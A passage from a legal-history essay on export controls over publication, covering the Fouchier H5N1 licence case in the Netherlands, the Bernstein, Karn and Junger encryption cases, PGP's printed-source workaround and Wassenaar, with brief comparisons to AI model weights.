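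By then the Dutch authorities had intervened. The EU's dual-use list included the virus and technology for developing or producing it. In March 2012 the Dutch government told parliament that anyone transferring detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a licence. It was still considering four options: full publication, full disclosure to a limited group, partial publication and no publication. CIDRAP, an American infectious disease centre, reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that Fouchier at first intended to publish without a licence. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

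He relented and applied for the licence under protest on 24 April 2012, a day after ministers had consulted foreign scientists and security experts in The Hague. The government granted it on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

The licence formally covered sending a manuscript from Rotterdam to the United States. But *Science* had received the original version the previous autumn, and American officials and advisers had been reading it for months, so a licence could do little to keep the findings from leaving Europe. Charatsis suggests that the Dutch government's real aim was to delay worldwide publication while officials weighed the risks. The government was using a rule about transfers to decide whether the paper should be published at all.

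### The 2013 ruling

The Erasmus Medical Centre objected to the licence requirement even after it had received the licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem, which ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. Both sides agreed that the list covered H5N1 and related technology, so the case depended on whether the exemptions for public information and basic research applied.

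Fouchier argued that his paper's contents were already in the public domain. Scientists had published methods for genetically modifying flu viruses since 2000, and others had already identified the mutations in viruses from earlier pandemics. The government replied that known methods can produce new results, and the court agreed. It found that Fouchier's team had made choices that led to something new, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign of its novelty. Since journals seldom accept papers that contain nothing new, hardly any research paper could count as public domain before publication under this reasoning.

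Fouchier's argument concerned what other people had already published. Neither Charatsis nor Enemark reports that he made the broader argument that publishing his findings would itself put them in the public domain, and that the exemption should therefore cover the steps leading up to publication. The court therefore did not directly reject that broader reading of the exemption, though it probably would have. It held that judges should interpret the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also relied on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to control materials related to such weapons.

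On basic research, Fouchier said he wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The government accepted that this aim might be fundamental but argued that the individual experiments had practical objectives. The court held that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. This is a strict test, since experimenters usually have to make something happen to learn why it happens. But Fouchier had weakened his position by saying publicly that the work would help with surveillance and vaccines. Enemark observes that scientists have a reason to call their research applied when they seek public money and basic when they want to avoid export controls.

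The American exemption for fundamental research would have avoided this dispute because, as Charatsis notes, it covered applied as well as basic research. American officials never required an export licence for Kawaoka's paper.

If the EU put model weights on its control list, the Haarlem court's reasoning would be awkward for an AI developer, which could show that general training methods were public but not that its own weights were.

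### What the appeal decided

In 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. The medical centre had received an unconditional licence, so a judgment could not improve its position. It had suffered no loss apart from its legal fees, and the importance of the question for future cases was not enough to justify a ruling. The court held that the government should not have considered the objection and that the district court should not have heard the case.

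After this result, the Haarlem court's interpretation of the exemptions no longer had legal force, but nobody had overturned the licence requirement. In *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), a set of written parliamentary questions and answers, the health minister maintained that the judgment left the export control system intact. Enemark thinks that European scientists still cannot know whether they need a licence to publish such work.

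Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, discussed the consequences in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015). He said most people involved believed the old rules still applied. A researcher could bring a new case after a refusal, or go to court without applying for a licence.

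Neither suing nor publishing without a licence is attractive to a working scientist. A court case can take years, during which the paper stays unpublished and competitors may publish first. Publishing without a licence risks prosecution, and a scientist who gets a licence no longer has grounds to sue. The American litigation over Stagg's technical data also ended as moot, without settling the legal position of someone who publishes information for the first time.

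The Dutch courts also left open whether Fouchier would have needed a licence to publish in a European journal. Van der Bruggen thought that formally he would not, but that the findings would have spread around the world within minutes or days. An online edition could still count as an export under the EU's broad definition. Charatsis adds that an author and an editor might both be exporters, and that a paper might need several licences if its reviewers lived in different countries.

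### The scientists' objections and the government's replies

Dutch researchers complained of censorship. *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a report by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), recalls their astonishment that officials had applied the regulation to a life-science manuscript for the first time. The European Society for Virology warned the president of the European Commission about delays to research that might be urgently needed for public health. Charatsis cites the society's estimate that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. Examining each one would give officials a large new workload, most of it on papers of no interest to a weapons programme.

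Ministers answered that a licence requirement was not a ban, since officials weighed each case and had allowed this paper to appear. The health minister added that nuclear scientists had long accepted limits on what they published about their methods and still made their results available. This partly answers the charge of outright censorship, but a scientist who must wait for an official's approval is under a prior restraint even if approval comes within three days.

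In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch government, 2012), ministers admitted that they had no policy for handling dual-use research at any stage from grant application to publication. Three years later, in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch government, 2015), they acknowledged that an export licence was the only legal means of preventing publication and applied only at the end of a project. By then the virus existed, Fouchier had announced it, and officials could do nothing about the risks of the experiment itself.

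The academy had proposed an independent committee to advise researchers much earlier in their work. The government agreed that early advice was desirable but thought universities, the national biosecurity office and the foreign ministry could provide it. Van der Bruggen objected that the biosecurity office and the ministry lacked independence, and that the risks of research went beyond export control.

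As a compromise, Enemark has proposed that a government that thought publication too risky could let the authors send their full findings to named scientists abroad. Fouchier had estimated that about 1,000 experts in more than 100 organisations could have received his findings. Enemark accepts that some recipients might pass the findings on, but argues that far fewer people would see them than if a major journal published them. The scheme might work for laboratory methods that take skill to use. It would be riskier for model weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, as the LLaMA leak showed.

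## Bernstein v. United States: encryption source code as speech

Until 2000, American export rules exempted most published information but not encryption software, which stayed controlled even if anyone could already get it. Putting an encryption program on the internet generally counted as exporting it. Judges therefore couldn't avoid the constitutional question by reading an exemption generously, as Judge Leval later did with Stagg's library books. They had to decide whether the government could require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing his code.

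The mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, won four rulings in a row between 1996 and 1999. None of them is binding precedent today.

### What Snuffle did

Encryption turns readable text into text that makes no sense without the right key. Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. The sender and recipient shared one secret key, and the program processed each message character by character, so two people could use it in a live conversation.

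Snuffle relied on a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short, fixed-length output from which nobody can work out the input. Programmers use hash functions for tasks such as checking that a file has not changed, but Bernstein used one to encrypt messages. Roughly speaking, a program of this kind feeds the secret key and some earlier text into the hash function, which returns numbers that look random to an outsider. The program uses these numbers to disguise the next characters. The recipient has the same key, so he can produce the same numbers and remove the disguise.

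Bernstein was also making a political point. The ITAR controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, according to the main appeals court opinion in the case, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999). Bernstein thought this was absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption program. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

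### What the State Department told him

Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle together with its source code, the program text that programmers read. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code, which a computer can run. On 30 June 1992 he asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered the paper and his two source files, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, set out the department's answers in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, December 1996).

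In August 1992 the department replied that Snuffle was a "defense article", the ITAR's term for items on its munitions list, and needed an export licence. It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside its control, so officials were prepared to treat a finished product more leniently than an academic's unfinished demonstration.

The reply did not make clear whether it covered the paper. After months of argument by letter, Bernstein sent a second request in July 1993 that listed five items separately: the paper, the two source files, and two explanations in English, one on using Snuffle and one on programming a computer to run it. In October the department answered that all five were defence articles, which meant he needed an arms licence to send his mathematics paper to a foreign journal.

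Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that it had meant only the two source files. It classed the English explanations as technical data and said the paper did "not appear" to be technical data. In July 1996, four years after his first request, it finally stated definitely that the ITAR did not cover the paper. It also told him that he could publish the explanations or teach from them, but would need a licence if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

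Fletcher cites statements from two other people who had similar trouble. Officials found that James Demberger had violated the ITAR by posting an encryption program online, and Philip Zimmermann faced a criminal investigation for publishing one.

### Why the exemption for published information did not help

The ITAR distinguished defence articles from technical data, the information needed to make or use those articles. The public-domain exemption applied only to technical data. The munitions list classed encryption software as a defence article, so the software would have stayed under control even if libraries held copies.

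The ITAR defined exporting a defence article as sending or taking it out of the country "in any manner". Patel thought it reasonably clear that uploading a program to a site foreigners could access counted as sending it abroad. Publishing encryption code online therefore required a licence, even if it had been published before.

Export rules treated an algorithm on paper as technical data but the same algorithm in machine-readable form as a product. In a parallel case, Philip Karn got permission to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

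Patel did not think the circularity Bernstein complained of made the public-domain exemption too vague, since its list of bookshops, libraries and so on was clear enough. She thought the problem was the licence requirement itself, so she treated it as a prior restraint.

The government defended the controls as a way to protect intelligence gathering. William Lowell, a State Department official, told the court that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to keep their messages from American agencies. He also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers.

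### April 1996: source code is speech

The government first asked Judge Patel to dismiss the case, arguing that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (April 1996), she held that the bar did not apply to nonfrivolous constitutional claims. To decide whether Bernstein's claim was frivolous, she had to consider whether source code was speech.

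Government lawyers argued that Snuffle was conduct. The Supreme Court protects conduct such as flag burning only if the person intends to convey a particular message and others are likely to understand it. The lawyers argued that a working encryption program would fail that test because its purpose is to encrypt data, not to communicate.

Patel replied that courts use the test only when there are no words to consider, and source code is writing. She could find no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French, since each is a system of meanings that some community understands. The code's usefulness did not change this. Recipes and instruction manuals are speech even though they exist to get something done, and music on a player piano roll is speech even though it directs the instrument rather than a musician. She thought the government's argument implied that speech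 lost protection as it became more useful, and she found no support for that in First Amendment law.

She also pointed out that copyright law protects computer programs as literary works, though she warned against stretching the comparison too far.

The piano roll goes furthest of these examples, because people don't need to be able to read one. It would support protecting object code too, and Patel remarked that even object code "operates as a 'language'". But in a footnote she left open whether low-level languages, those closest to the machine, are speech. Bernstein's case did not depend on the answer, because his code was in C, which people can read.

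The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed the lawsuit, announced that no American court had previously held source code to be speech under the First Amendment (EFF, 1996). But Patel had only refused to dismiss the case, and she stressed that she had decided nothing of substance except that source code was speech and that a court could hear the claim. She had not yet considered whether the government could require a licence for that speech.

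### December 1996: the ITAR licence as a prior restraint

Both sides then asked for judgment without a trial. The government argued that the ITAR's controls were unrelated to the content of speech and easily survived intermediate scrutiny. Patel thought this missed the danger of licensing, which is that an official with no clear standard and no deadline can suppress or delay speech he dislikes, even under a rule with a neutral purpose.

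She therefore asked whether the scheme had the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*. There are three:

1. The official must decide within a short, specified time.
2. A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
3. The government must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove its case there.

The ITAR had none of these safeguards. It set no deadline for licensing decisions and provided no judicial review, so the government never had to defend a refusal in court. Bernstein had appealed within the department in September 1993, and his appeal was still pending when Patel wrote her first opinion more than two and a half years later. Officials could also revoke a licence without notice whenever they thought it "otherwise advisable".

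Patel had some evidence that this discretion affected what people said. A 1996 report by the US National Research Council found that software companies were reluctant to criticise the export rules openly because they feared officials would treat their next application less favourably.

It was debatable whether the third safeguard applied. In a 1990 case about licences for sex businesses in Dallas, three Supreme Court justices had said that a city need not always start the lawsuit, because a business that needs a licence to operate has every reason to sue. Patel thought the encryption rule was closer to film censorship, because it singled out one subject and required a separate licence for each item, and an applicant might not think a single licence worth a court case.

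Judge Patel found that national security did not justify the scheme, because the government's interest in reading foreign messages did not meet the kind of test two justices had described in the Pentagon Papers case. They had written that the government could stop a publication only if it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Judge Warren had thought that an article on the hydrogen bomb met that kind of test.

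Patel ruled more narrowly on technical data, blocking those rules only where they concerned encryption, because she had to follow *United States v. Edler* (1978). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, had read the ITAR's technical data controls narrowly and upheld them. Patel doubted that the decision was still sound, and noted that the Justice Department's own lawyers had advised three times between 1978 and 1984 that the ITAR's restrictions on scientific speech were unconstitutional.

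Patel also struck down two exemptions meant to protect scientists, one for fundamental research and one for principles commonly taught in universities. Cryptographers routinely published algorithms, but the munitions list covered cryptographic algorithms, so a researcher could not tell whether her work was exempt without asking the government first. Exemptions too vague to rely on may deter nearly as much publication as having none.

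### August 1997: the same result under the EAR

Three weeks before that ruling, President Clinton had ordered that control over exports of non-military encryption move to the Commerce Department. Commerce issued its new rules on 30 December 1996, and Bernstein added the department to his lawsuit.

The move to the EAR might have solved Bernstein's problem, because the EAR excluded published information and software from control. But Clinton's order and the new rules denied encryption software that exclusion, as well as those for fundamental research and teaching. The government's stated reason was that it controlled the software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any information it conveyed. The rules also added the special definition of export, now in section 734.17, that covers posting encryption software online.

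The EAR made an exception for print, so a book containing encryption source code was exempt but a disk with the same code was not. At the hearing, government lawyers defended this distinction by saying that turning a printed listing into a working program took considerable skill. Patel answered, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1997), that the rule would then stop only the less capable foreigners, who were presumably the smaller threat. The Commerce Department had also reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read, so even a book might not be exempt.

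Her criticism is persuasive about foreign intelligence services, which could have hired someone to type in the printed code. It is weaker if the government mainly wanted to slow the spread of encryption among ordinary users, because few of them would have typed in a program from a book.

Bernstein also argued that the Berman Amendment protected his software as informational material. He contended that its exception for items under national security control covered only items controlled in 1994, when Congress last amended it. Patel disagreed and read the exception as letting officials remove an item's protection later by adding it to the control list.

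Bernstein won again on the First Amendment. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application, but they could avoid that limit by referring the application to the president. Internal appeals only had to be decided within a "reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard Judge Patel considered no real limit.

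She left open the possibility that the government had the authority to regulate encryption source code, but said it had to do so within the limits of the First Amendment. She wrote that Bernstein's side treated the consequences of speech as irrelevant, while the government acted as if it could separate what code did from what it expressed.

Her injunction was also narrow. It protected only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She could have blocked the rules nationwide but chose not to because the questions were new and complex. Two weeks later she suspended the injunction while the government appealed.

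### May 1999: the appeals panel

A Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Betty Fletcher, who wrote the majority opinion, first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as a whole without applying for a licence. Under an earlier Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks, a speaker can do so if the rules give officials substantial power to discriminate among speakers and are closely enough connected with expression to create a real risk of censorship.

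The first condition was easy to meet. Like Patel, Fletcher thought a standard based on national security and foreign policy interests was hardly better than none. The government promised that officials would not abuse their power, but she considered this irrelevant because people may censor themselves merely because an official could refuse them a license.

The second condition depended on how programmers use source code. Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers, who explained that they use code to express ideas more exactly than they could in English. Other researchers can then compile the code and test whether the method is secure. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, used square roots as an example. The definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one. An ancient method is to guess the root, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and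 repeat until the answer is close enough. A few lines of code express that method precisely. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

The government largely accepted this but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without informing anybody. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she reasoned that a little "direct functionality" could not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

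Her second answer is much stronger than her first. Compiling code takes a few keystrokes, and when Bernstein suggested that code on paper had no function, Patel herself dismissed the suggestion as "specious."

Fletcher also rejected the argument that the rules were a general law that only happened to affect speech, like a building code that applies to newspaper offices. Building permits give officials only occasional chances to punish a critic, whereas the encryption rules regularly gave them scientific writing to review. It made no difference that the rules covered only exports, because the First Amendment protected Bernstein's right to address foreigners too.

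She then tested the EAR against *Freedman*. The results for the two sets of rules were similar:

| Safeguard | ITAR (Patel, December 1996) | EAR (Fletcher, May 1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision within a short, specified time | No time limit | 90 days, but no limit after referral to the president or on internal appeal |
| Prompt review by a court | None | None |
| Government must go to court and prove its case | No such duty | Left open, as the rules had already failed the other two |

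Fletcher called her holding narrow. She held that the rules were unconstitutional because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and thought much of it surely was not. She left open whether object code qualified as expression, and whether the rules were aimed at the content of speech, which would have called for strict scrutiny. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so she did not have to consider an exception for such a danger.

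Her remedy was broader than her reasoning. She assumed the Commerce Department could have written separate rules for object code and hardware, but she declined to edit the regulations line by line to save the parts covering them, and upheld Patel's declaration in full.

### The argument from function

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use source code to express ideas, but thought its basic purpose was to control computers. In his view, source code is a tool for building an encryption machine, which most people value because it keeps their messages secret. Few of them can read the code or want to discuss it. He therefore considered exporting the code more like conduct than speech.

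Nelson concluded that Bernstein should not have been able to challenge the rules as a whole. A speaker can do that only if a law is aimed at expression, or at conduct commonly associated with expression, such as picketing. The EAR covered encryption hardware and software but not printed articles, which suggested to him that the government was concerned with what the products did. He would have sent the case back for Patel to decide whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein, and thought Bernstein might well win on that basis.

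Fletcher's majority opinion considered how cryptographers used source code, while Nelson's dissent considered how everyone who received it used it. Fletcher objected that Bernstein had submitted extensive evidence of expressive use and the government had submitted nothing in reply. That was a good answer in this case, but the government might have done better if it had submitted evidence about ordinary users.

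Snuffle also helped Bernstein's case because it was short, unfinished and partly a protest against the export rules. A company trying to post a complete encryption product would have found it harder to present its code as a scientific argument.

Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's majority opinion because programmers communicate in source code, but he also accepted as valid Nelson's view that code has a function the First Amendment does not protect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

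### How the case ended

The government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel ruled, the court granted the request and withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*).

The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could publish most encryption source code without waiting for a licence, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, he filed an amended complaint, which is dated January 2002 in the docket.

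The government responded in October 2002 by telling the court that it would not enforce several parts of the remaining rules, according to a press release that McCullagh (2002) forwarded to his mailing list in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes the Justice Department's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, assuring the court that the regulators did not want researchers at conferences to email them "every time they change something in an algorithm".

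In July 2003 Patel relied on these assurances to end the case. She found that Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of prosecution and so lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. She did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional, and said he could return if he ever faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" for a specific activity. According to Information Security News, his lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail the lawsuit.

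The changes gave Bernstein most of the freedom he had asked for and spared the government a final ruling against it. Other researchers gained less, because the government lawyer's assurance in Bernstein's lawsuit did not amend the regulation.

### What precedent is left

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *Bernstein* that the First Amendment protects source code, as EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* reports, but the opinion lost all binding force when the court withdrew it. Even before then, it would have bound only federal courts in the nine western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Only the Supreme Court could have settled the matter nationwide, and the case never reached it. People still often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech, and First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 decision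 the leading case on encryption and free speech.

Patel's rulings still stand, but a trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges. Her April 1996 opinion only refused to dismiss the case. Her 1997 decision formally replaced the one from December 1996, and it concerned rules that the government has since rewritten. Other courts can adopt her reasoning, Fletcher's or Nelson's, whichever they find convincing. Lawyers who need a surviving appeals court ruling that the First Amendment protects source code have to cite *Junger v. Daley*, a case from Ohio.

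Even if the panel's opinion had stood, it would not have ended all licensing of published code. Fletcher objected to a licence that officials could refuse for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no appeal to a court. The government could have answered her main objections by setting clear criteria and a time limit and allowing prompt judicial review, while still requiring a licence before first publication. She did not have to decide whether such a scheme would be constitutional.

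## Karn, Junger and the rule that let encryption code be published

Bernstein was one of three Americans who challenged the encryption rules in court in the 1990s. Philip Karn, an engineer, lost in Washington. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost at trial and won a partial victory on appeal. None won a lasting appeals court ruling that the government could not require a licence to publish code. But in January 2000 the government dropped that requirement for most published source code.

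### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several encryption methods in its fifth part. The department replied within three weeks that anyone could export the book, but that this did not apply to disks of the same code, which readers could order from the author. A week later Karn asked about a disk of his own containing the printed code. The department classed it as a defence article. Karn appealed to the department's officials twice without success, then sued in September 1995.

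In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the trial judge, Richey (1996), saw the case as an example of people needlessly involving courts in policy decisions. He held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the department put on the munitions list, including its decision that a particular disk matched a listed description, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained.

Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code and the comments programmers had written in it for human readers. A footnote suggests that he doubted this, since he described source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". Karn argued that the disk was pure speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. Richey answered that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for regulating, whatever form the speech takes. The government wanted to keep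 foreign messages readable, a purpose unrelated to any idea on the disk, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

Richey applied it very leniently. Karn pointed out that anyone abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to look into it. He also refused to weigh the burden on speech against the harm to security, because he would have had to assess that harm. He found the rule narrow enough partly because Karn had not shown that it stopped him from spreading the same information in other ways. Karn had offered the book as proof that the rule was irrational, but it in effect helped the government by showing that he had another way to publish the code.

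Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. But intermediate scrutiny is a very weak test if a judge accepts the government's account of the danger without evidence that a control reduces it. Less than a month later, Judge Patel took the speech claim far more seriously in her first opinion in Bernstein's case.

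While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In January 1997, the appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, without deciding the constitutional questions.

### PGP on paper

The State Department's answer about Schneier's book was useful to Philip Zimmermann, who had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He had released it in a hurry in 1991. In *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995), he explains that a Senate bill had urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to the contents of messages, and that he wanted PGP in circulation before such software became illegal. According to The Independent, a friend copied the program to the internet. It soon spread abroad, and from 1993 federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for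 illegal export.

Prosecutors closed the investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes one of them, William Keane, warning that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first". No court ever decided whether an American who posted a program at home had exported it when foreigners downloaded it. The investigation had still made people cautious. Zimmermann's preface left out Hal Finney, who had worked on the second version of PGP, because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors.

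While Zimmermann was still under investigation, he had MIT Press publish PGP's full source code as a book. Readers could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. He asked the State Department for the same clearance that Schneier's book had received, expecting that officials would find it politically difficult to block the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described rebuilding PGP from a scanned copy at the University of Bremen. International distributors were selling the book even though the department had not cleared it.

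Activists did the same on a larger scale in 1997 with PGP 5. Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. cited the EAR's exception for printed code in its licence. The source code filled twelve volumes and 6,000 pages, which a group led by the Norwegian Ståle Schumacher took to Norway. According to an account quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008), over 70 people spent more than 1,000 hours in total on the work. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that the electronic version had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably after someone exported it illegally. Scanning the printed code was slower, but it gave Europeans a copy obtained without breaking American law.

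### Junger and the precedent that survived

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and officials found that four were on the control list. They also told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained listed code. Instead of applying for a licence, he challenged the rules as a whole.

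The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that source code's function overshadows its expression. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know and think about programming (Martin, 2000). In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He wrote that the code's function did not remove its protection, though a court should consider that function when judging the government's reasons for regulating.

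Martin then discussed a more demanding form of intermediate scrutiny than Richey's. The government must show that the harms it fears are real and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. Karn's point about copies abroad would have been relevant under this test, because restricting code that foreigners already have may achieve very little.

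The court did not decide whether the encryption controls were constitutional. The government had changed them after the judges heard argument, so Martin sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could still challenge the amended rules as a whole. The court also left open whether the licence requirement was a prior restraint, which had been Judge Fletcher's main concern in Bernstein's case. *Junger* binds federal courts in only four states, and Martin ruled only on source code, leaving undecided the status of object code and any other file that only a machine can use.

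### From licence to notice

The new rules, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. The agency, which later became BIS, said they were partly meant to take account of open-source software development. People could now export publicly available encryption source code without review if they sent the agency the code's web address or a copy by the time of export. They could give this notice by email and did not have to wait for a reply, and officials had no power to refuse. Code whose commercial users had to pay a royalty came under a separate exception with the same notice requirement.

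Knowingly exporting the code to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, was still illegal. But the agency said that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to those countries, so the publisher did not have to know who the recipients were.

The rule was clearer about first publication than the EAR's general exemption. It covered source code that "would be considered publicly available" and required notice only by the time of export, so it applied even to code that nobody had posted yet. A programmer could therefore publish code for the first time without permission.

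The government still had power over published encryption code, which remained subject to the EAR and was exported under a licence exception that officials could later narrow. The agency also put the rule into force before receiving public comments, saying that it concerned military and foreign affairs. Another administration could have reversed the rule just as quickly.

After later amendments, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* places publicly available encryption source code outside the EAR, even if commercial users must pay a royalty. Section 734.7(b) is worded more awkwardly. In the eCFR's August 2026 version, it keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). Someone who publishes the source code can therefore publish the compiled program too, but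 anyone who publishes only the compiled program must rely on another provision.

Most publishers no longer have to send the email. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) limited the duty to "non-standard cryptography", roughly methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The agency expected the change to cut notices about public code by 80%. Publishers who still have to notify must write again if the code's web address changes, but not each time they revise the code.

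The government never adopted Bernstein's argument that code is speech, and section 742.15 still gives Clinton's "functional capacity" reason for the controls.

### What Wassenaar's members agreed in 1998

The original Wassenaar text exempted both mass-market encryption software and software in the public domain, as Cyber-Rights and other campaigners reminded its members. American rules were stricter, and the Clinton administration spent two years trying to persuade other governments to tighten theirs. In Vienna in December 1998, the 33 members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) described this as closing "a significant loophole". In return, members lifted controls on all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper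 may have to try 256 times as many for a 64-bit key as for a 56-bit one.

The public-domain exemption survived. After the first news reports suggested otherwise, the free-software project GNU began looking for people outside the Wassenaar countries to continue its encryption work. GNU's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the project then read the text and found that the exemption still seemed to cover free software. *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, by the Australian digital rights group EFA, reached the same view about the free version of PGP.

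Germany's economics ministry also claimed success, in a statement that Kuner (1998) translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*. The ministry pointed out that the rules on public-domain products had not changed, and that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless members agreed to renew it. It added that some states had wanted special treatment for products with "key recovery", which gives the authorities a way to obtain a user's key, but had failed to get it. Kuner says the ministry meant the United States.

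For the next thirteen months, the Wassenaar list exempted published encryption code while the United States controlled it. The United States was free to be stricter than the list, but it had failed to persuade other members to control free software, perhaps because it had argued mainly about trade. Its envoy, David Aaron, spoke of levelling the playing field for exporters, but that argument did not cover programs given away for free, which had no sales to protect.

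Wassenaar members soon removed the 64-bit limit, and in June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed American companies to export stronger mass-market products to most countries after a 30-day review.

### Why the government gave way

When the White House announced its new encryption policy in September 1999, Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein's favor was four months old and still stood. The litigation probably explains the special treatment of source code, although the government had won against Karn and in the first round against Junger, and had asked for a rehearing in Bernstein's case. The lawsuits don't explain why the same rule let companies sell finished encryption products to almost any private customer abroad after a technical review, since none of the three plaintiffs had sued on behalf of the software industry.

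Commercial pressure explains that part better. Microsoft and Intel complained that other countries' laxer rules put them at a disadvantage, according to a news report archived by FITUG, a German internet association. The government first tried in Vienna to get its trading partners to restrict their own companies. Nine months later, it announced that it would loosen its restrictions on American companies. In the January 2000 rule, it even promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members.

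The availability of foreign encryption products made those complaints credible, but the government had refused to accept it as a legal argument. The U.S. Departments of State and Commerce's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* in Karn's case states that Clinton had found that encryption exports could do harm even if buyers could get comparable products elsewhere. He had therefore barred the use of the EAR's usual procedure for releasing such items. Foreign products seem to have influenced policy mainly by taking sales from American companies.

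Evasion seems to have played some part in ending the controls, and many campaigners give it the credit. *The PGPi scanning project*, by Muffett, quotes Ian Grigg's view that the government made "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". But PGP had escaped in 1991, and the controls lasted another eight years. Evasion made them look foolish well before they became expensive in lost sales. They probably still had some effect, because large software companies obeyed the law. Strong encryption built into an ordinary office program would have reached many people who would never go looking for PGP.

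### Models that few can train

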